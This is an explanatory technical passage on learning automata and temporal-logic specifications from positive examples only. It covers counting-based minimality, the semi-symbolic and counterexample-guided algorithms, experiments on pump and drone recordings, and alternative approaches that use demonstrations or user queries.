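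Not every language-minimal automaton has the lowest count. In the pump example with n = 4, "one or more a's" accepts 6 words up to length 6, while the rule about runs of a's accepts 59, so counting excludes the latter. The two answers at n = 2, where the relevant length is 2, tie at three words each. "Only a's, or the empty word" accepts the empty word, a and aa, while "ends in a" accepts a, aa and ba. Up to length 3, the first accepts four words and the second accepts seven. The proof works for any length of at least 2n − 2, so choosing a longer length can change which language-minimal automaton has the lowest count.

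### How hard the counting problem is

The number of accepted words can be exponential in n, but a computer can count them quickly without listing them. For each state, it stores how many words of length m lead there, then follows the transitions to get the counts for length m + 1. This works because every word leads to exactly one state in a DFA.

Bordais and Neider proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a suitable DFA with a count of at most k exists. The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed DFA in polynomial time. To show that it is NP-hard, they start from a version of SAT in which each clause contains either only negated variables or only unnegated ones. They translate each formula into positive words and values of n and k. The limit on the count keeps certain words in separate states, because merging them would make the automaton accept too many extra words. The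 limit on states forces other merges, which determine a truth value for each variable and a variable that satisfies each clause.

Because the problem is in NP, a SAT solver can also determine whether a DFA with a count of at most k exists, and binary search can find the lowest such k. The number of calls is polynomial in n and the number of letters. With three letters and n = 8, there are 7,174,453 words up to length 14, so 23 calls suffice. The symbolic algorithm has a much weaker guarantee, since each step removes at least one of these words from the language but the algorithm could still take millions of steps.

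The hardness result applies to finding a DFA with the lowest count. A language-minimal DFA need not have the lowest count, so there may be a faster way to find one.

### Tests of the counting approach

Bordais and Neider tested their approach on the 28 samples that Roy and colleagues had used, with the same limit of 1,000 seconds. They implemented the binary search with integer linear programming, which minimises a sum of whole-number variables subject to linear inequalities, rather than with a SAT solver. The program was much slower than the symbolic algorithm at n = 4 and did little better at n = 6, where they could compare only those samples on which it sometimes finished in time.

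Bordais and Neider suggest three possible reasons. The symbolic algorithm never needed more than about 20 steps on these samples, so its poor theoretical bound made no difference. SAT solvers may also suit the problem better than integer programming. Finally, finding the lowest count may be harder than finding a language-minimal automaton.

Counting was more useful for choosing a better starting point. Bordais and Neider wrote a heuristic that searches for an automaton with a low count, which then replaces "accept everything" as the first automaton in the symbolic algorithm. The heuristic works as follows:

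1. It generates 100 random transition tables with n states and keeps the best one. For each possible initial state, it makes a state final only if a positive word ends there. Any other final state would only increase the count.
2. It tries every change to a single transition and makes the one that lowers the count most. It repeats this until no change helps, which usually takes about 30 steps.
3. It repeats the whole procedure 50 times and returns the automaton with the lowest count.

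Bordais and Neider tried this on the ten samples that took the symbolic algorithm at least 500 seconds, nine with n = 8 and one with n = 7. Excluding the heuristic's run time, the new starting point made the symbolic algorithm much faster on five samples. It didn't help on the other five, and on one of those the algorithm was slower than before. With the heuristic's run time included, the combination was still clearly faster on three samples. Very low starting counts tended to go with shorter run times, but at higher counts they found no clear relationship. They suggest running the symbolic algorithm with and without the heuristic in parallel.

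The final automaton is still language-minimal because the symbolic algorithm continues until no stricter one exists. But as in the pump example, a different starting point can lead to a different language-minimal automaton.

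## Learning a temporal formula from positive examples only

Some language-minimal automata use counting rules that no LTLf formula can express. The odd rule for the pump at n = 4, for example, depends on whether the length of a run is a multiple of 4. An engineer who wants a formula therefore cannot rely on learning an automaton and translating it. Roy and colleagues instead search directly for a language-minimal formula of size at most n.

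The symbolic algorithm for automata doesn't work for temporal formulas, because it compares languages by tracking at most n² pairs of states. A formula has no states, and the smallest DFA equivalent to a formula of size n can have on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states. Two such automata have up to 2^(2ⁿ⁺¹) pairs of states, and a word that distinguishes the two formulas may have to be that long. The bound is 65,536 steps for n = 3 and a 617-digit number for n = 10.

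### An earlier method for part of the logic

In *Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only*, Ehlers, Gavran and Neider (2020) avoided this difficulty by restricting the learner to properties of infinite words that can be expressed in both linear temporal logic (LTL) and ACTL, a logic for statements about all possible futures of a system. Universal very-weak automata represent exactly these properties.

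In *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*, Gavran (2022) explains how the automaton works. It follows every possible path through its states at once and rejects a word if some path stays in a rejecting state forever. Its only loops lead from a state back to itself, so it can be split into chains of states, each describing one way to violate the specification. The rule G(request → F grant) needs a single chain of two states. The automaton can move from the initial state to the rejecting state at any request that does not come with a grant, and it stays there until a grant arrives.

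The fragment excludes F G p, for example, which means that from some point on, p always holds. To reject words in which p keeps failing, the automaton would have to enter and leave a rejecting state repeatedly, which requires a loop through two states. Gavran writes that the fragment still covers the vast majority of specifications found in case studies.

The user sets a maximum chain length n, and the learner combines all chains of up to n states that reject none of the positive examples. Adding a chain can only make the automaton stricter, so there is exactly one strictest language for each n, and increasing n never makes it more permissive. Neither property holds for DFAs or LTLf formulas. Because there are many possible chains (32,768 for three symbols and n = 3), the algorithm lists only those that cannot be extended to reject more words without also rejecting a positive example.

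Ehlers and his co-authors tested the method on the AMBA AHB protocol, a standard for communication between components on a chip. They generated random positive examples from known formulas. With enough examples, the learner found an automaton that represents the correct formula. With only a few, the automata became large and hard to interpret, because a small sample contradicts few chains and the automaton then includes many rules that hold only by chance.

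### Two algorithms for the full logic

Roy and colleagues call their faster algorithm semi-symbolic, because the solver handles only part of the comparison between two formulas. To show that one formula rejects something another accepts, the solver needs to construct only one word. To show that one language contains another, it would have to consider all words. The algorithm therefore checks containment outside the solver, by translating both formulas into DFAs. It works as follows:

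1. The current formula is *true*, and the list of negative words is empty.
2. The solver looks for a rival of size at most n that accepts all the positive examples, rejects all the words on the negative list, and rejects at least one word that the current formula accepts. If there is none, the algorithm returns the current formula.
3. If the rival is stricter than the current formula, it becomes the current formula.
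4. Otherwise, the rival accepts some word that the current formula rejects. The algorithm finds such a word and adds it to the negative list, which excludes the rival.

It then repeats the process from step 2. Step 4 cannot exclude an improvement, because any formula stricter than the current one also rejects the new word. (The paper describes this word the wrong way round, as one that the current formula accepts and the rival rejects. Such a word would not exclude the rival, and Roy corrects the step in his thesis.)

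Suppose there are two recordings of a pump, one with two steps and one with three, and the pump is on (p) throughout both. With n = 2, a run might look like this:

| Current formula | Rival | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | p | the rival is stricter | adopt p |
| p | X p | the rival accepts "off, on", which p rejects | add "off, on" to the negative list |
| p | G p | the rival is stricter | adopt G p |
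| G p | none | | return G p |

As with automata, the result depends on which candidates the solver finds first. If it finds X p first, the algorithm adopts X p because it is stricter than *true*. Suppose the next candidate is p. It accepts a one-step recording with the pump on, which X p rejects because there is no second step. The algorithm adds this recording to the negative list, which excludes p, F p and G p. It then returns X p, which requires only that the pump is on at the second step. This formula is also language-minimal, since neither it nor G p is stricter than the other.

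Being on the negative list therefore means only that the current formula rejects a word, not that the word is evidence of a failure. In this run, the algorithm labelled a short recording of a working pump as negative, although nobody had observed or judged it.

Roy and colleagues' other algorithm, which they call counterexample-guided, relies on such words even more. The solver looks for any formula within the size bound that fits the positive examples and the negative list and is not on a second list of discarded formulas. If this formula is equivalent to the current one, the algorithm discards it. If it is stricter, the algorithm adopts it and adds a negative word that excludes the old formula. Otherwise, the algorithm adds a negative word that excludes the new formula. Both algorithms guarantee language minimality, but the counterexample-guided one can waste time on variants of a formula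 it already has, such as p ∧ p and p ∨ p when it has p. The semi-symbolic algorithm excludes these variants in step 2.

### Twelve known formulas

Roy and colleagues compared the algorithms on the 12 specification patterns used in the experiments with noisy labels. They generated 10,000 positive words of ten steps from each pattern, set n = 10 and limited each run to 1,000 seconds. The semi-symbolic algorithm was 173.9% faster on average.

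Roy and colleagues limited comparison words to eight steps because no solver could construct words as long as the theoretical bound for n = 10. This limit speeds up the search but removes the guarantee of language minimality. For example, the formula ¬XXXXXXXX p, which has size 10, rejects a word only if p holds at the ninth step. It accepts every word of up to eight steps, so no comparison word within the limit can show that it is stricter than *true*. They acknowledge that this version does not solve the original problem, but consider its formulas good enough in practice.

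In five of the 12 cases, the semi-symbolic algorithm learned a formula that implied the original, meaning that every word that satisfies the learned formula also satisfies the original. The counterexample-guided algorithm did so in three cases. Some words may still satisfy the original but not the learned formula, and Roy and colleagues do not report how many of the five formulas were equivalent to the original.

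In the other seven cases, the learned formula accepts at least one word that the original rejects. The size bound can explain at most two of these cases, because ten of the 12 patterns, as written, have size 9 or less. For those ten, the original was itself a possible answer, so a language-minimal formula could not be strictly more permissive. In at least five of the seven cases, then, either each formula accepts words that the other rejects, as with X p and G p, or the search ended before it reached a language-minimal formula. The examples may have made the first outcome more likely. They all had ten steps, so a formula could become stricter just by rejecting shorter words, as X p does.

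### Formulas for a drone

Roy and colleagues also applied both algorithms to 10,000 words from a simulated drone that followed policies from reinforcement learning. They had divided the words into three clusters, which were meant to represent different strategies. With n = 10, comparison words of up to eight steps and a one-hour limit, the semi-symbolic algorithm was 260.73% faster on average, or about 3.6 times as fast.

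The paper reports two of the learned formulas, and Roy's thesis adds two more:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F glide → G glide | The drone either always glides or never glides. |
| G(yaw change → roll change) | Whenever the yaw angle changes, the roll angle changes too. |
| G(low battery → G low battery) | Once the battery is low, it stays low. |
| G(F target → target) | If the drone is at the target later, it is already there now. |

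The algorithm took 36 seconds to find the formula about gliding. Gaglione and colleagues report in their overview that the three clusters were not separable and that the formulas described the whole data set. The formulas therefore give some information about the drone, but not about how its strategies differ.

According to the formula about the target, a drone that starts away from the target never reaches it. Every example has to satisfy the learned formula, so none of the recordings it was learned from can show the drone arriving. The formula correctly describes those recordings, but using it as a requirement would forbid the drone from flying to its target.

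### Unseen behaviour counts as forbidden

In *Intelligent Formal Methods*, Neider (2022) presents learning from positive examples as one of several ways to help engineers write specifications. A formula learned for this purpose should describe intended behaviour, and language minimality can then cause two opposite errors.

Suppose a hospital records an infusion pump during treatments that all go well, so the alarm never sounds. At n = 3, G ¬alarm is language-minimal and therefore a possible answer. A pump that correctly sounds the alarm when a tube is blocked would violate this formula.

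The opposite error arises when a recording contains an unnoticed fault, such as a pump that keeps running after the bag is empty, because the learned formula then cannot forbid that fault.

More positive examples can correct only one of these errors. A single recording of a justified alarm rules out G ¬alarm. But more positive examples can never rule out the fault, because each only adds another word that the formula must accept. Somebody has to remove the faulty recording or label it as negative.

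### Other substitutes for negative examples

Researchers studying how to learn from demonstrations have made other assumptions to compensate for missing negative examples. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz look for short formulas that distinguish the demonstrations from random runs in the same environment. To generate these runs, they need a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Roy and colleagues point out that their own method doesn't need access to such a model of the system.

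Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that whatever sets the demonstrations apart from random behaviour reflects the task. This is safer than language minimality for facts that hold regardless of what the demonstrator wants. If a drone's battery cannot recharge in flight, a low battery also stays low in random flights, so the battery formula does not help distinguish the demonstrations from them. A language-minimal learner may still choose this formula because it rejects words, even though those words describe impossible flights. The comparison with random runs is less reliable for rare dangers. If a robot moving at random rarely reaches the stairs, the comparison gives little evidence that it should avoid them.

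Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator follows the rules while trying to keep some cost low. The demonstrations need not be optimal and may, as Fahim and colleagues note, take a longer path than necessary. Under this assumption, if a robot goes a long way around a carpet, the direct route was probably forbidden. If it takes the direct route instead, that doesn't suggest the longer route is forbidden, because the robot had no reason to take it. A language-minimal formula may forbid the untaken route in both cases. The cost assumption is safer when the engineer has a good idea of which cost the demonstrator was trying to keep low, and it misleads the learner if the detour was just a habit.

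Jha and colleagues (2019) learn formulas about real-valued signals in *TeLEx*. The user provides a template such as G(speed < c), and the learner chooses numerical limits that fit the recordings tightly. If the highest recorded speed is 27, c will be only slightly above 27. This assumes that the recordings come close to the permitted limits. If the real limit is 30 but nobody drove that fast, the learned rule is too strict. However, an engineer can easily read and correct a single number, and the template prevents irrelevant rules like X p. This makes the approach safer than language minimality when the engineer knows the form of the rule but not the values.

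Two recent works still include bad behaviour. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes learning specifications from examples of good and "possibly also" bad behaviour, and cites Chou and his co-authors for learning from demonstrations. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) replaces recordings with probabilistic models of a system. The negative examples can be models of undesirable strategies, which an engineer can build without anyone carrying out the strategies. The learned formula must exclude these strategies but need not forbid everything else that the positive models leave out. This is safer than language minimality if the engineer can think of the relevant bad strategies in advance.

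Roy and Huang's learner asks a user instead. For the pump, it could ask about the one-step recording that the semi-symbolic algorithm had labelled as negative. If the user accepts that recording, the learner rules out X p and keeps G p.

They tested the learner on 36 target formulas, again with a program acting as the user. The learner found every target when it compared all the remaining candidates, up to 5.1 million of them. After ten initial labelled traces, it needed 6.2 more answers on average, or 2.5 when it asked only about traces that were possible in a given environment. The program always answered correctly, but a person might not. Since the learner removes every formula that contradicts an answer, a single mistake would eliminate the formula the user has in mind.
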